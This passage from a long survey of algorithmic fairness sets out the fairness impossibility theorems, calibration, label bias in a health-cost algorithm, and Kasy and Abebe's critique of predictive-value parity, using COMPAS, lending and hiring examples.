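- Group Y: FPR = 3/7 × 2/3 × 0.50 = 14%

Giving Y the same false negative rate as X, 25 percent, would raise its false positive rate only to 21 percent. If the court instead gave Y both of X's error rates, it would flag 225 of Y's 300 reoffenders and about 233 of the 700 others, and Y's PPV would fall to 0.49.

The identity has one exception besides equal base rates. A tool that never flags anyone wrongly has a PPV of 1 and a false positive rate of zero in every group, and its false negative rates can be equal too. If it flags exactly half of the reoffenders in each group and nobody else, it satisfies PPV parity and separation without predicting perfectly. But 25 percent of the unflagged members of X would reoffend, compared with 18 percent of the unflagged members of Y, so FOR parity fails. If FOR parity is also required, a tool can meet all the requirements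 only if it predicts perfectly or the base rates are equal.

Chouldechova also worked out how unequal error rates would affect sentences if flagged defendants received the maximum penalty for their offense and all others the minimum. Among people who do not reoffend, the average penalty would then differ between the groups by the difference in false positive rates multiplied by the gap between the maximum and minimum. With a one-year gap and ProPublica's error rates, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve 2.6 months longer on average than white defendants who would not. Among those who would reoffend, the difference would be 2.4 months. Criminal history does not fully explain the disparity in error rates. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a higher-risk score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants before adjustment, and 1.7 times as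 high after adjusting for age, sex, prior offenses and the seriousness of the charge.

Under the identity, a designer can still choose which equality to give up. To keep PPV equal while lowering the Black false positive rate to the white level, COMPAS would have to miss about 70 percent of Black reoffenders instead of 28 percent. Chouldechova suggests that letting PPV differ may be preferable in at least some cases, and shows that even a small difference in PPV makes many more combinations of error rates possible.

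### The theorem for scores

Chouldechova's result concerns yes-or-no decisions. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, without assuming any cut-off. They consider three conditions:

- Group calibration.
- Balance for the negative class: people who do not have the outcome receive the same average score in each group.
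- Balance for the positive class: people who have the outcome receive the same average score in each group.

The two balance conditions correspond to equal false positive and false negative rates. In the worked example, the score is calibrated but unbalanced. Reoffenders' scores average 0.5 in X and 0.4 in Y, while non-reoffenders' scores average 0.33 in X and 0.26 in Y.

The theorem is that a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the available information predicts every outcome perfectly. The core of the proof takes a few lines. Let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y the average score of people with it. A group's overall average score is then (1 − p)x + py. If the score is calibrated, this average must equal the base rate p, because among people with any given score, the scores add up to the number of people who have the outcome.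 So in each group

(1 − p)x + py = p, or equivalently x = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − y)

Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups. If the base rates differ, the equation can then hold for both groups only when y is 1 and x is 0. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, everyone with the outcome must score exactly 1 and everyone without it exactly 0, which is perfect prediction.

If the base rates are equal, the equation is the same for both groups and the three conditions can all hold. For example, a score that gives everyone the base rate meets all three, although it does not distinguish between people. Other scores may still violate them.

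Kleinberg and colleagues assume nothing about how the scores are produced, so their theorem applies to a judge's estimates, to software, and to methods that involve chance. They also prove that a score can approximately meet all three conditions only if base rates are approximately equal or prediction is approximately perfect.

### What the theorems leave undecided

Neither theorem establishes which criterion fairness requires. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly decline to recommend how to handle the conflict, and Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". Philosophers have since defended opposite answers to the question of which criterion fairness requires.

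The theorems weaken two arguments from the original dispute. ProPublica could no longer treat unequal error rates as sufficient evidence of a defect specific to COMPAS, because any imperfect tool with the same PPV in both groups would have produced unequal error rates from these base rates. Northpointe also could not answer the complaint about false positives by pointing to PPV parity, which is part of the reason the error rates differ in this population. A Black defendant who would not reoffend still faces a higher chance of detention than a white defendant who would not. Whether this wrongs the Black defendant depends on what the groups are owed, which cannot be derived from the theorems.

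Two further limits of the theorems led to new work in 2026. The theorems show that some violation must occur but do not give a usable measure of how large it must be. They also treat base rates as fixed, although a decision rule may influence how people behave.

### How much unfairness must remain

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, address the size of the violations. Their result requires only that a score be calibrated over the population as a whole. For a yes-or-no outcome and two groups, it is

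miscalibration + imbalance = mean squared error × [P(group 1 | outcome) − P(group 1 | no outcome)]

Miscalibration here is the difference between the groups' outcome rates at each score, summed with the most weight on scores that are common and that both groups receive. Imbalance is the difference between the groups' average scores among people with the same outcome, weighted in a similar way. The mean squared error is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, which is coded as 1 or 0. The bracketed term measures how much larger group 1's share is among people with the outcome than among people without it. It is zero when the groups' base rates are equal.

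Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget". In the worked example, the mean squared error is 0.19, and group X makes up 57 percent of reoffenders and 46 percent of everyone else, so the budget is about 0.021. Because the score is calibrated in both groups, imbalance accounts for all of it. The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues follows, because if miscalibration and imbalance are both zero, either the error or the bracket must also be zero.

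Another version, for yes-or-no decisions, defines miscalibration as the gaps in PPV and FOR, and imbalance as the gaps in true and false positive rates. Applying it to ProPublica's counts for Black and white defendants gives a budget of 0.026. Imbalance accounts for 56 percent of this, the FOR gap for 30 percent and the PPV gap for the rest. By this measure, 44 percent of the disparity in COMPAS lay in the predictive values that its defenders relied on.

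Adjusting a tool without making it more accurate can therefore only exchange one kind of violation for another, while reducing its accuracy increases the total. Elzayn and Goldin checked this by training several kinds of model on the COMPAS data. Models that used more features had smaller errors and less total unfairness, consistent with the identity. Standard methods for improving fairness tended to reduce one violation while increasing another, and the total usually grew.

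Gaps in opposite directions cancel out in the total, so a score that overstates a group's risk at some values and understates it at others could have a small total and still treat many people badly. The researchers describe the identity as a constraint on what is possible, not as a way of deciding which violations are acceptable.

They also show that the conflict need not arise when outcomes have more than two values. Suppose an outcome is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and a score records only which half it falls in, so everyone receives either 0.25 or 0.75. Suppose also that 90 percent of the people in the upper half and 10 percent of those in the lower half belong to group 1, and that the groups do not otherwise differ. The average outcome is then 0.7 in group 1 and 0.3 in the other group. Yet people with the same score have the same average outcome in both groups, and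 people with the same outcome always receive the same score. The score is therefore calibrated and balanced, although its predictions are imprecise.

### When people respond to the classifier

Equal base rates are one of the exceptions to both theorems, and Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, ask whether an institution could bring them about. In their model, as in Knowles, Persico and Todd's model of police searches, incentives shape base rates. Each person chooses whether to comply with some requirement, such as paying taxes, and complying has a private cost. The institution sees only a noisy signal of that choice and uses it to make a favorable or unfavorable decision. Penn and Patty call the benefit of a favorable decision the stakes.

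Complying raises a person's chance of a favorable decision from the false positive rate to the true positive rate, since the positive outcome in this model is compliance. A person therefore complies when

stakes × (true positive rate − false positive rate) ≥ cost of complying

The institution first equalizes the error rates by making some decisions partly at random, then sets the stakes for each group so that the same share of each group complies. The two groups then have equal error rates and equal base rates, so their tables of results are identical, and separation, PPV parity and FOR parity all hold. Penn and Patty prove that such an arrangement always exists, even if it must never discourage anyone from complying. But the same decision may have different consequences depending on the group.

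Whether equal compliance requires unequal stakes depends on how costs are distributed. Suppose that the average cost of complying is 0 in group A and 1 in group B, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. People with negative costs comply without any reward, so 50 percent of A and 16 percent of B would comply if there were none. If the stakes are equal, a smaller share of B than of A finds compliance worthwhile at any level of reward. One solution is to give B a reward large enough to raise its compliance to 50 percent, while making a favorable decision worth nothing to members of A. In general, equal compliance requires unequal stakes whenever one group's costs are higher throughout the distribution.

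If A's costs are more spread out, with a standard deviation of 2, the same stakes can produce equal compliance rates in both groups. A reward that makes compliance worthwhile for everyone whose cost is below 2 brings both groups to 84 percent. But if B's average cost is −1 instead of 1, equal stakes produce equal rates only when the institution penalizes compliance so heavily that 16 percent of each group complies. Without any incentive, 50 percent of A and 84 percent of B would comply.

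The earlier theorems still hold for whatever base rates result, but the method moves the choice from the decision rule to the consequences of the decision. Penn and Patty compare unequal stakes to means-tested benefits and fines that rise with income, but leave open whether unequal stakes would be justified between social groups. The method applies only to behavior that people can still change in anticipation of the decision, so it cannot equalize rates of an existing disease or of crimes already committed.

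## What computer scientists found a calibrated score can hide, 2017 to 2023

Models trained in the ordinary way, with no attention to fairness, tend to produce scores that are roughly calibrated in every group. Designers can therefore often get calibration without extra work, although the impossibility theorems can make it look like something they must give up equal error rates to achieve. This is much of the attraction of sufficiency for computer scientists, but it also raises the question of how much a calibrated score reveals about fairness.

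### Sufficiency as a by-product of accurate prediction

Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, worked out when calibration comes free. In unconstrained learning, an algorithm simply looks for the score with the smallest average error on the training data. They measure how far a score departs from sufficiency by its sufficiency gap:

sufficiency gap = average of |P(outcome | score) − P(outcome | score, group)|

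A gap of 0.03 means that once a person's score is known, learning their group changes the estimated probability by three percentage points on average.

The benchmark is the best possible score, which gives each person the true outcome rate among people with the same features and the same group. A learned score's excess risk is the amount by which its expected error exceeds the benchmark's. If error means squared error, the main theorem is

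sufficiency gap ≤ 4 × √(excess risk)

and the same bound holds for the calibration gap. An excess risk of 0.0001, for example, limits both gaps to 0.04. The bound for a single group is looser when the group is small. With the same excess risk, it is about 0.06 for a group that makes up a tenth of the population.

Suppose 60 percent of the people in one group who score 0.5 have the outcome. The best possible scores for these people average 0.6, so the learned score is off by at least 0.1 for them on average, which adds to its excess risk. A score with very little excess risk therefore cannot have many errors like this.

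Excess risk is small only if there is enough training data, the model is flexible enough, and the features capture most of the difference that group membership makes to the outcome. COMPAS fails the last condition for sex, which its score ignores. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that fewer than half of the women in Broward County with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60 percent of the men with that score.

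Liu and colleagues tested the theory on census data about 48,842 people, using logistic regression to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. When the model could use race and gender, the groups' outcome rates were statistically compatible in every tenth of the score range. Removing the group variable made calibration only slightly worse. As the training set grew, the sufficiency gap shrank, and for race it approached zero. The separation gap did not shrink, which is consistent with the impossibility theorems.

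Passing a test of sufficiency may therefore show only that the model was trained well. Liu and colleagues conclude that calibration is an appropriate fairness standard only where one would expect unconstrained learning with enough data to be fair.

Failing a calibration test can be more informative than passing one. In *Designing equitable algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) estimated diabetes risk from age and body mass index for 18,000 adults in a US health survey. Screening typically benefits patients whose risk is above 1.5 percent. When the model ignored race and ethnicity, an estimated risk of 1 percent corresponded to an actual rate of about 0.5 percent among white patients and 1.6 percent among Asian patients. As a result, nearly 14 percent of Asian patients would miss a screening they could expect to benefit from, and about 9 percent of white patients would undergo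 one whose expected benefit was too small to justify it. Adding race and ethnicity to the model removed these systematic errors.

### Redlining with a calibrated score

A calibrated score need not be accurate, since even giving everyone their group's base rate satisfies calibration. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe how a bank that wants to avoid lending to Black applicants could exploit this. In their example, Black and white applicants within each zip code default at similar rates, but Black applicants tend to live in zip codes where defaults are more common. The bank scores applicants by zip code alone and ignores everything else it knows about them.

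For example, suppose that 1,000 white and 1,000 Black people apply for loans, and that a loan is worth making if the chance of repayment is at least 80 percent. In both races, 90 percent of applicants with strong financial records would repay, compared with 50 percent of those with weak records. The applicants live in two neighborhoods. North has 800 white and 200 Black applicants, and 80 percent of each group have strong records. South has 200 white and 800 Black applicants, and only 40 percent of each group have strong records. The repayment rate is then 82 percent in North and 66 percent in South, for both races. A bank that scores by neighborhood lends to everyone in North and nobody in South.

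| | By neighborhood: white | By neighborhood: Black | By record: white | By record: Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans made | 800 | 200 | 720 | 480 |
| PPV (borrowers who repay) | 82% | 82% | 90% | 90% |
| FOR (refused applicants who would repay) | 66% | 66% | 50% | 50% |
| Strong applicants refused | 80 of 720 (11%) | 320 of 480 (67%) | 0 | 0 |

Both ways of scoring satisfy group calibration, PPV parity and FOR parity, so these criteria don't distinguish between them. But when the bank scores by neighborhood, it refuses two thirds of the Black applicants with strong records. This also costs the bank money, because the bank makes 1,000 loans with 180 defaults instead of 1,200 with 120. Scoring by neighborhood is discrimination in Becker's sense, and it closely resembles redlining, the now illegal practice of denying loans to whole neighborhoods.

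Error rates would be a better warning sign here, but not a clear one. A lender using the neighborhood score would refuse 76 percent of the Black applicants who would repay and 17 percent of the white applicants who would. Scoring by record narrows the gap, but the lender would still refuse 38 percent and 18 percent. To detect the redlining, an auditor has to ask what information the score leaves out. Multicalibration, a stricter condition, can also require calibration among applicants with strong records. The neighborhood score would fail that requirement because it gives such applicants in South a 66 percent chance of repaying, when 90 percent of them would repay.

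The same trick works with any group whose average risk falls on the side of the cut-off that suits the designer. If white defendants are low-risk on average, a court could give them all that average score and detain none of them, including those who are dangerous. Corbett-Davies and Goel also show that broad categories such as "low" and "high" risk can be calibrated even when the designer has used a lower cut-off for one group than for another, which is a version of infra-marginality. A developer can produce the same pattern without bad intentions by carelessly discarding useful information.

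### When the recorded outcome is biased

An auditor could expose a redlining bank by using the information the bank ignores. Label bias is harder to detect because it affects the outcome data that the auditor would use. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) notes that both calibration and equal false positive rates implicitly assume that the recorded labels represent what the algorithm is meant to predict. It adds that papers on fairness often acknowledge possible label bias but rarely measure it.

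*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, a 2019 study by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, is the best-known exception. The researchers examined a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to choose patients for programs that give extra help with complex health needs. By industry estimates, such tools assess about 200 million people a year. At the hospital they studied, patients above the 97th percentile of the risk score qualified automatically, and those above the 55th were referred to their doctor for consideration. The researchers had the scores, insurance claims and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015.

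The algorithm did not use race. It predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year, and its score was roughly calibrated for those costs. At the median score, costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5 percent of scores, they averaged $35,541 and $34,059.

The score was not calibrated for illness. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia than white patients with the same score. Black patients generated about $1,801 less in annual costs than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate prediction of costs understated how ill Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower costs, including barriers to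 getting care, discrimination and distrust of the health system.

To estimate the effect on enrollment, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The Black share of those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. This increase probably overstates what a better algorithm could achieve, because the simulation used illnesses recorded during the year being predicted.

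A second experiment gives a more realistic figure. The researchers trained three new models in the same way but on different labels, and compared the patients each model placed in the top 3 percent.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
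| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the Black share without a fairness constraint. Doctors' judgment made much less difference. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those actually enrolled, compared with 18.3 percent in a simulation that enrolled patients at random among those with similar scores.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Replacing the cost label with an index of health and cost reduced this excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

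Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by testing calibration with illness as the outcome, though their study is sometimes described as a failure of calibration. An auditor with only the cost data would have found almost nothing wrong. The study undermines the claim that a score is fair because it is calibrated for whichever outcome its developer chose.

Label bias can also arise when the label appears to measure the right thing. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues trained a second diabetes model to predict whether a doctor had ever diagnosed the disease. Patients who rarely see a doctor can have diabetes without a diagnosis, and Black patients tend to visit primary care doctors less often than white patients with similar health. The model underestimated risk in all groups, especially among Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, when judged against a label that also used blood tests, which the survey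 gave to everyone. Including race and ethnicity did not fix this, because the model was learning each group's rate of diagnosis.

With a biased label, using more information can make predictions worse, which complicates the lesson of the redlining example, where more information was the remedy. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* revisits the health-cost case to examine which risk factors a model should use. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues explain that a model that has to predict costs can estimate medical need better if it uses only current health and ignores demographics and past spending, because among equally ill patients those factors mostly indicate who has access to care.

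*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) measures bias in algorithms that evaluate applications by changing the name and pronouns in an application and observing how the score changes. If the label favors one gender by a fixed amount, even a perfect predictor of that label will reproduce the bias to the extent that the application reveals gender. Some bias can remain even when the label is accurate.

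Corbett-Davies and Goel call label bias "perhaps the most serious obstacle facing fair machine learning", but they say its severity depends on the outcome being predicted. In lending, a missed payment is itself the event the lender wants to predict. The race of people arrested for violent crime seems to match victims' reports of offenders' race fairly well. For drug crimes, however, US police are substantially more likely to arrest Black and Hispanic people than white people who commit the same offenses.

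Researchers have recently looked for biased labels and the errors they cause. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that a method called AEquity could identify the least biased of the three health labels using data from only 1,024 patients, though someone must already have collected a better label.

In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) re-examined the health-cost algorithm using 48,784 synthetic patient-years that Obermeyer and colleagues had released in place of the confidential records. They converted the score into a predicted number of chronic conditions and grouped patients with similar predictors of illness into five sets. Overall, the predictions looked accurate, averaging 1.35 conditions against 1.36 observed. But they were 0.78 conditions too low in the sickest set, which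 contained a third of patient-years, and too high in the other four.

The score underpredicted Black patients' conditions by 0.65 more than white patients'. Part of this gap arose because the score was too low for both races in the sickest set, which contained 49 percent of Black patient-years and 33 percent of white ones. A racial gap also remained within that set. A model trained on illness instead of costs had no detectable average error in any set. The data are synthetic, so the exact figures may not hold for the original patients, but they suggest that the cost label harmed Black patients by understating severe illness in both races, and more so in Black patients.

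### Judging decisions by their consequences

Corbett-Davies, Goel and their colleagues argue that without calibration, it is unclear how a score can measure risk at all. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues, who include Goel, describe calibration as a principle of fairness, because decisions based on calibrated scores treat people with similar risks similarly. They recommend checking calibration across groups even where law or public opinion rules out using race in the model. But they deny that calibration is enough to make decisions equitable.

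Corbett-Davies and Goel object to PPV parity and FOR parity, as they do to equal error rates, because of infra-marginality. Camp (2025), in *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios*, strengthens this argument. Suppose a score is calibrated across two groups, higher scores mean higher risk, and higher scores are increasingly common in one group relative to the other. At any cut-off that selects some but not all people, the group with the higher base rate then has a higher selection rate and a higher false positive rate. Its PPV and FOR are also higher or, in special cases, equal to the other group's. COMPAS roughly fits these conditions, and its PPV and FOR were both higher for Black defendants.

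Corbett-Davies and Goel's alternative, like Petersen and Novick's in 1976, starts from the costs and benefits of each decision. In a simple model of pretrial detention, a court should detain a defendant when

risk of a violent crime ≥ cost of detention / benefit of preventing the crime

If preventing a crime is worth twice the cost of detaining someone, the cut-off is a 50 percent risk. The same cut-off applies to everyone only if the costs and benefits are the same for each person. Detaining a single parent may do more harm than detaining someone without children, which could justify a higher cut-off for parents. A court might also have better options than detention, such as rehabilitation. The score should estimate risk as accurately as possible, and deciding what to do about that risk is a separate question of policy.

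The 2023 version of Corbett-Davies and Goel's paper, written with three more colleagues, extends the argument to cases where people disagree about goals. A college might want both a well-prepared class and a diverse one. The paper proves that many popular fairness criteria almost always lead to a policy that people with a broad range of views on how to balance these aims would all reject in favor of some other feasible policy. One of the criteria it considers is a causal form of FOR parity, which requires that rejected applicants from each group would have been equally likely to graduate if admitted.

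People who judge a policy by its consequences still have to decide how to weigh them. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues give the example of a city that pays for rides to court so that fewer people go to jail for missing a hearing. Black residents live farther from court on average, so their rides cost more. In a simulation with a fixed budget, the policy that most increased court appearances added 730 but gave only about 30 percent of the rides to Black residents. Giving them half the rides added 710 appearances. When the researchers surveyed 144 Americans about such options, only 19 percent chose the policy with the most appearances, and an equal split was the most popular choice.

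Knowing everyone's exact probability of missing court would not resolve this disagreement. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues also accept that someone could defend a fairness constraint as a moral rule to follow regardless of its results. But they found that researchers who propose such constraints almost never discuss their moral basis.

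## The objection that equal predictive value accepts existing inequality, from 2020

Corbett-Davies and Goel objected that a sound decision can fail PPV parity and FOR parity. In *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Kasy and Abebe (2020) argue that a decision-maker can satisfy PPV parity while preserving or even increasing inequality, both between groups and within them.

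### Merit as the decision-maker defines it

Their argument starts from merit, their term for whatever the decision-maker wants to predict. Merit is productivity for an employer, repayment for a bank, and reoffending for a court, so the word implies no praise. They contrast merit with the outcome that matters to the person being judged, such as income or time in jail.

Suppose an employer pays every worker the same wage and wants to hire anyone whose merit exceeds it. Kasy and Abebe measure unfairness by the gap

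E[merit | hired, group 1] − E[merit | hired, group 0]

If merit is 1 for a productive worker and 0 for an unproductive one, this is the difference between the groups' PPVs. The hit-rate test for police searches uses the same quantity.

Now suppose the employer knows everyone's merit and the wage is between 0 and 1. Productive workers bring a profit and unproductive ones a loss, so an employer who cares only about profit hires exactly the productive applicants. Everyone hired from either group then has a merit of 1, so the averages are equal and the employer satisfies PPV parity. FOR parity also holds, because nobody the employer rejects is productive.

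This proof holds regardless of how many productive people each group contains, or why. If 80 percent of one group and 8 percent of the other have the necessary skills because schools turned the second group away, an employer who hires 80 percent of the first group and 8 percent of the second passes the test. According to Kasy and Abebe, a violation can arise only if the employer is not maximizing profit, measures merit badly or predicts it imperfectly. They conclude that the criterion makes the decision-maker's own goal the standard of fairness.

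The proof holds only if merit has just two values. If some productive workers are more productive than others, an employer with perfect knowledge can maximize profit and still violate parity, because one group's hires may be more productive on average. One of Kasy and Abebe's own examples, described below, has this feature.

### The three complaints

One complaint is that PPV parity legitimizes any inequality that merit justifies, whatever caused the differences in merit. Imagine that 70 percent of group 0 and 50 percent of group 1 are productive, but the employer cannot tell who is. If the wage is low enough, the employer hires everyone, with PPVs of 70 and 50 percent. The employer then gets a perfect test of productivity and hires only those who pass. Both PPVs rise to 100 percent, so the unfairness is gone by this criterion, but 30 percent of group 0 and 50 percent of group 1 no longer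 get jobs.

Kasy and Abebe also object that the criterion is "narrowly bracketed", meaning it concerns only how the algorithm treats people and leaves out the advantages they already have. Their example is the abolition of affirmative action. Two groups are the same size, and half of each is productive. Members of group 0 start with one unit of welfare that members of group 1 lack, and a job adds one unit for anyone. At first the government subsidizes hiring from group 1 so generously that the employer hires everyone in that group, along with the productive half of group 0. When the subsidy ends, the employer hires only the productive half of each group.

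| | With the subsidy | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| PPV, group 1 | 50% | 100% |
| PPV, group 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Average welfare, group 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Average welfare, group 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Variance of welfare, everyone | 0.19 | 0.50 |

Abolishing the subsidy achieves PPV parity. It also doubles the welfare gap between the groups and more than doubles the variance across the population.

The remaining complaint is that parity between groups does not limit inequality within them. In Kasy and Abebe's example, productivity is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3 in group 1, and equally likely to be 1 or 2 in group 0. The employer knows everyone's productivity and pays a wage of 0.7, so anyone with a productivity of at least 1 gets a job. The average productivity of those hired is 2 in group 1 and 1.5 in group 0. A new law requires equal averages, and the employer complies by no longer hiring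 the less productive half of group 0. If a person's welfare is their productivity plus one unit for having a job, the variance of welfare across the population rises from about 1.2 to 1.6. The whole increase occurs within group 0, because the people who lost their jobs were already worse off than the rest of the group.

This result is sensitive to the wage. The employer could also comply by hiring the unproductive quarter of group 1, which would bring both averages to 1.5. Below a wage of two thirds that is the cheaper option, and the same law would then reduce the variance to 0.75. So the example establishes that PPV parity does not protect people from greater inequality within their group, but not that it generally causes it. (Within-group inequality is also a different complaint from within-group unfairness, in which a decision-maker passes over someone for a less promising member of the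 same group.)

Kasy and Abebe derive a more general result about small changes to a decision rule, which explains why helping a disadvantaged group can widen the gap in PPV. Hiring one more person from a group raises the group's PPV only if that person is more likely to succeed than its average hire. Suppose an employer has hired 100 people from each group, and 60 succeed in the disadvantaged group and 80 in the other. The employer then hires ten more people from the disadvantaged group, each with a 50 percent chance of success. The group's expected PPV falls from 60 to about 59 percent and the gap widens, even if all ten are worth their wage and badly need the work.

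### The COMPAS simulation

Kasy and Abebe tested whether this happens in real data, using ProPublica's COMPAS records. They compared the actual scores with two hypothetical sets. In one, they lowered every Black defendant's score by a point and raised every white defendant's score by a point, as a kind of affirmative action. In the other, they imitated perfect prediction by giving a 10 to everyone who went on to reoffend and a 1 to everyone else. They then estimated how much time defendants would have spent in jail under each set, using a machine learning method that lets a score's effect vary with race, sex, age, criminal record and charge.

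| | Scores adjusted by race | Actual scores | Perfect prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV, Black defendants | 67% | 64% | 100% |
| PPV, white defendants | 55% | 60% | 100% |
| Average jail time, Black defendants | 49.1 days | 53.0 days | 65.9 days |
| Average jail time, white defendants | 36.9 days | 29.5 days | 42.9 days |
| Racial gap in jail time | 12.2 days | 23.5 days | 23.0 days |
| Interquartile range, all defendants | 23.8 days | 25.0 days | 59.9 days |

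The gap in positive predictive value shrinks from 12 points to 4 and then to zero. Kasy and Abebe report that inequality rises at each step, both between and within racial groups, but the gap between groups grows only at the first step. Moving from the actual scores to perfect prediction leaves the racial gap in jail time almost unchanged in days and reduces it in relative terms, from 1.8 times as much jail time for Black defendants to about 1.5 times. The interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of defendants, widens greatly at that step. Since the racial gap barely moved, most of the extra spread must lie within the groups.

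Some of that spread comes from how the scenario is built. About the same share of defendants counts as higher-risk as before, but average jail time rises from 43.6 to 56.7 days because nearly half of all defendants now receive the maximum score of 10. The simulation assumes that judges would respond to a 10 as they do today, but a court that knew who would reoffend might well respond differently. The estimates also rely on the strong assumption that defendants with the same recorded characteristics but different scores do not differ in other ways that affect jail time. The comparison counts only days in jail, so it leaves out the benefits of preventing crimes and of sparing people whom COMPAS wrongly flagged.

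### How sufficiency widens a gap between groups

A short calculation makes the between-group part of the objection more precise. Write p for PPV, q for FOR, b for a group's base rate and s for its selection rate. The identity from the first section, b = sp + (1 − s)q, can be solved for the selection rate, as Benger and Ligett do:

s = (b − q) / (p − q)

Under sufficiency, p and q are the same in both groups. Subtracting one group's selection rate from the other's therefore gives

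gap in selection rates = gap in base rates / (p − q)

If the positive decision goes to the more likely cases, p − q lies between 0 and 1, so the gap in selection rates is never smaller than the gap in base rates. In the worked example, p is 0.6 and q is 0.2. The base rates of groups X and Y differ by 10 points, and dividing by p − q, or 0.4, gives the 25-point gap between their selection rates of 50 and 25 percent. With the same p and q, base rates of 55 and 25 percent would produce selection rates of 87.5 and 12.5 percent.

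The difference p − q measures how well the decision separates people who have the outcome from people who do not. When prediction is perfect, p − q is 1 and the two gaps are equal. Among decisions that satisfy sufficiency, less accurate ones therefore exaggerate group differences more. In Kasy and Abebe's first example, better prediction widened the gap in hiring, but only because the employer had previously hired everyone.

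The way COMPAS violated sufficiency reduced this effect. In ProPublica's data, the base rates for Black and white defendants differed by 12 points and the selection rates by 24. If both groups had instead had a PPV of 61 percent and an FOR of 32 percent, halfway between their actual values, the formula would give selection rates of about two thirds for Black defendants and a quarter for white defendants, a gap of roughly 41 points.

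PPV parity alone does not have this consequence, because it is compatible with equal selection rates, as Garg and colleagues showed. The widening comes from also requiring FOR parity, so full sufficiency requires large gaps. Kasy and Abebe's examples use only PPV parity and show that it permits large gaps.

### How much of the objection applies to separation

In an appendix, Kasy and Abebe also prove the same result for equal true positive rates. An employer who knows everyone's merit and maximizes profit hires every productive applicant, so the true positive rate is 100 percent in each group. Separation, like sufficiency, takes the decision-maker's chosen outcome as given, disregards what people already have, and places no limit on inequality within groups, so those complaints apply equally to both criteria.

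The widening of gaps is different. Let t be the true positive rate and f the false positive rate, both equal across groups. A group's selection rate is then tb + f(1 − b), and the gap between two groups is

gap in selection rates = gap in base rates × (t − f)

Since t − f is at most 1, separation can only preserve or shrink the gap in base rates. The table compares rules for groups X and Y, whose base rates are 40 and 30 percent.

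| Rule | X selected | Y selected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency, with the original PPV and FOR | 50% | 25% | 25 points |
| Perfect prediction | 40% | 30% | 10 points |
| Separation, with X's error rates in both groups | 50% | 46% | 4 points |
| Independence, with X's selection rate in both groups | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

Someone who objects to unequal treatment of groups therefore has a stronger case against sufficiency than against separation. The case is weaker if they are worried about consequences, because the table does not show how selection affects people. If selection means detention, the rule with the small gap detains 208 more members of Y, most of whom would not have reoffended, than the rule with the large gap.

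### Whether the unfairness lies elsewhere

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden does not deny the inequality but replies that a prediction can be fair even if its use has unjust results, because the injustice may lie in the background conditions of society or in what people do with the prediction. (The philosopher Hinsch similarly separates procedural fairness from distributive justice.) On this view, the best remedy is often to leave the algorithm alone and turn to other measures, such as criminal justice reform, reparations, changes to the tax code or different risk cut-offs for different groups.

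Hedden compares this to congestion pricing, a charge for driving in a city at busy times. The charge reduces traffic but takes a larger share of poor drivers' incomes. Hedden thinks a city would do better to keep the simple charge and cut income tax for low earners than to abandon the charge or add complicated exemptions, because the city has two goals and can use a separate policy for each.

The analogy works only if someone cuts the tax. Hedden concedes that the separate remedy may be politically impossible, and that algorithm designers often lack the power to adopt it. A company that sells risk scores to police departments cannot reform the tax code or dictate how officers use the scores. Using a fair algorithm may also reinforce stereotypes in ways no other policy can undo. In such cases, Hedden thinks there can be good reason to modify or abandon the algorithm, but denies that this makes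 the algorithm itself unfair.

Hedden therefore disagrees with Kasy and Abebe less than it seems. Hedden defends calibration of predictions and explicitly rejects PPV parity as a requirement. One suggested remedy, different cut-offs for different groups, would often make the decisions violate sufficiency. Kasy and Abebe criticize a standard for decisions. A court could consistently accept both positions by keeping its scores calibrated and choosing its cut-offs with inequality in mind. The remaining dispute is over who should act when nobody else will, and Hedden leaves open how far companies' and governments' obligations extend.

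### What is wrong with accurate but unequal selection

If an employer judges everyone accurately, it is not obvious what rejected applicants can complain about. *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* (Eidelson, 2021) compares two explanations of their complaint, both of which apply even when the predictions are as accurate as the facts allow.

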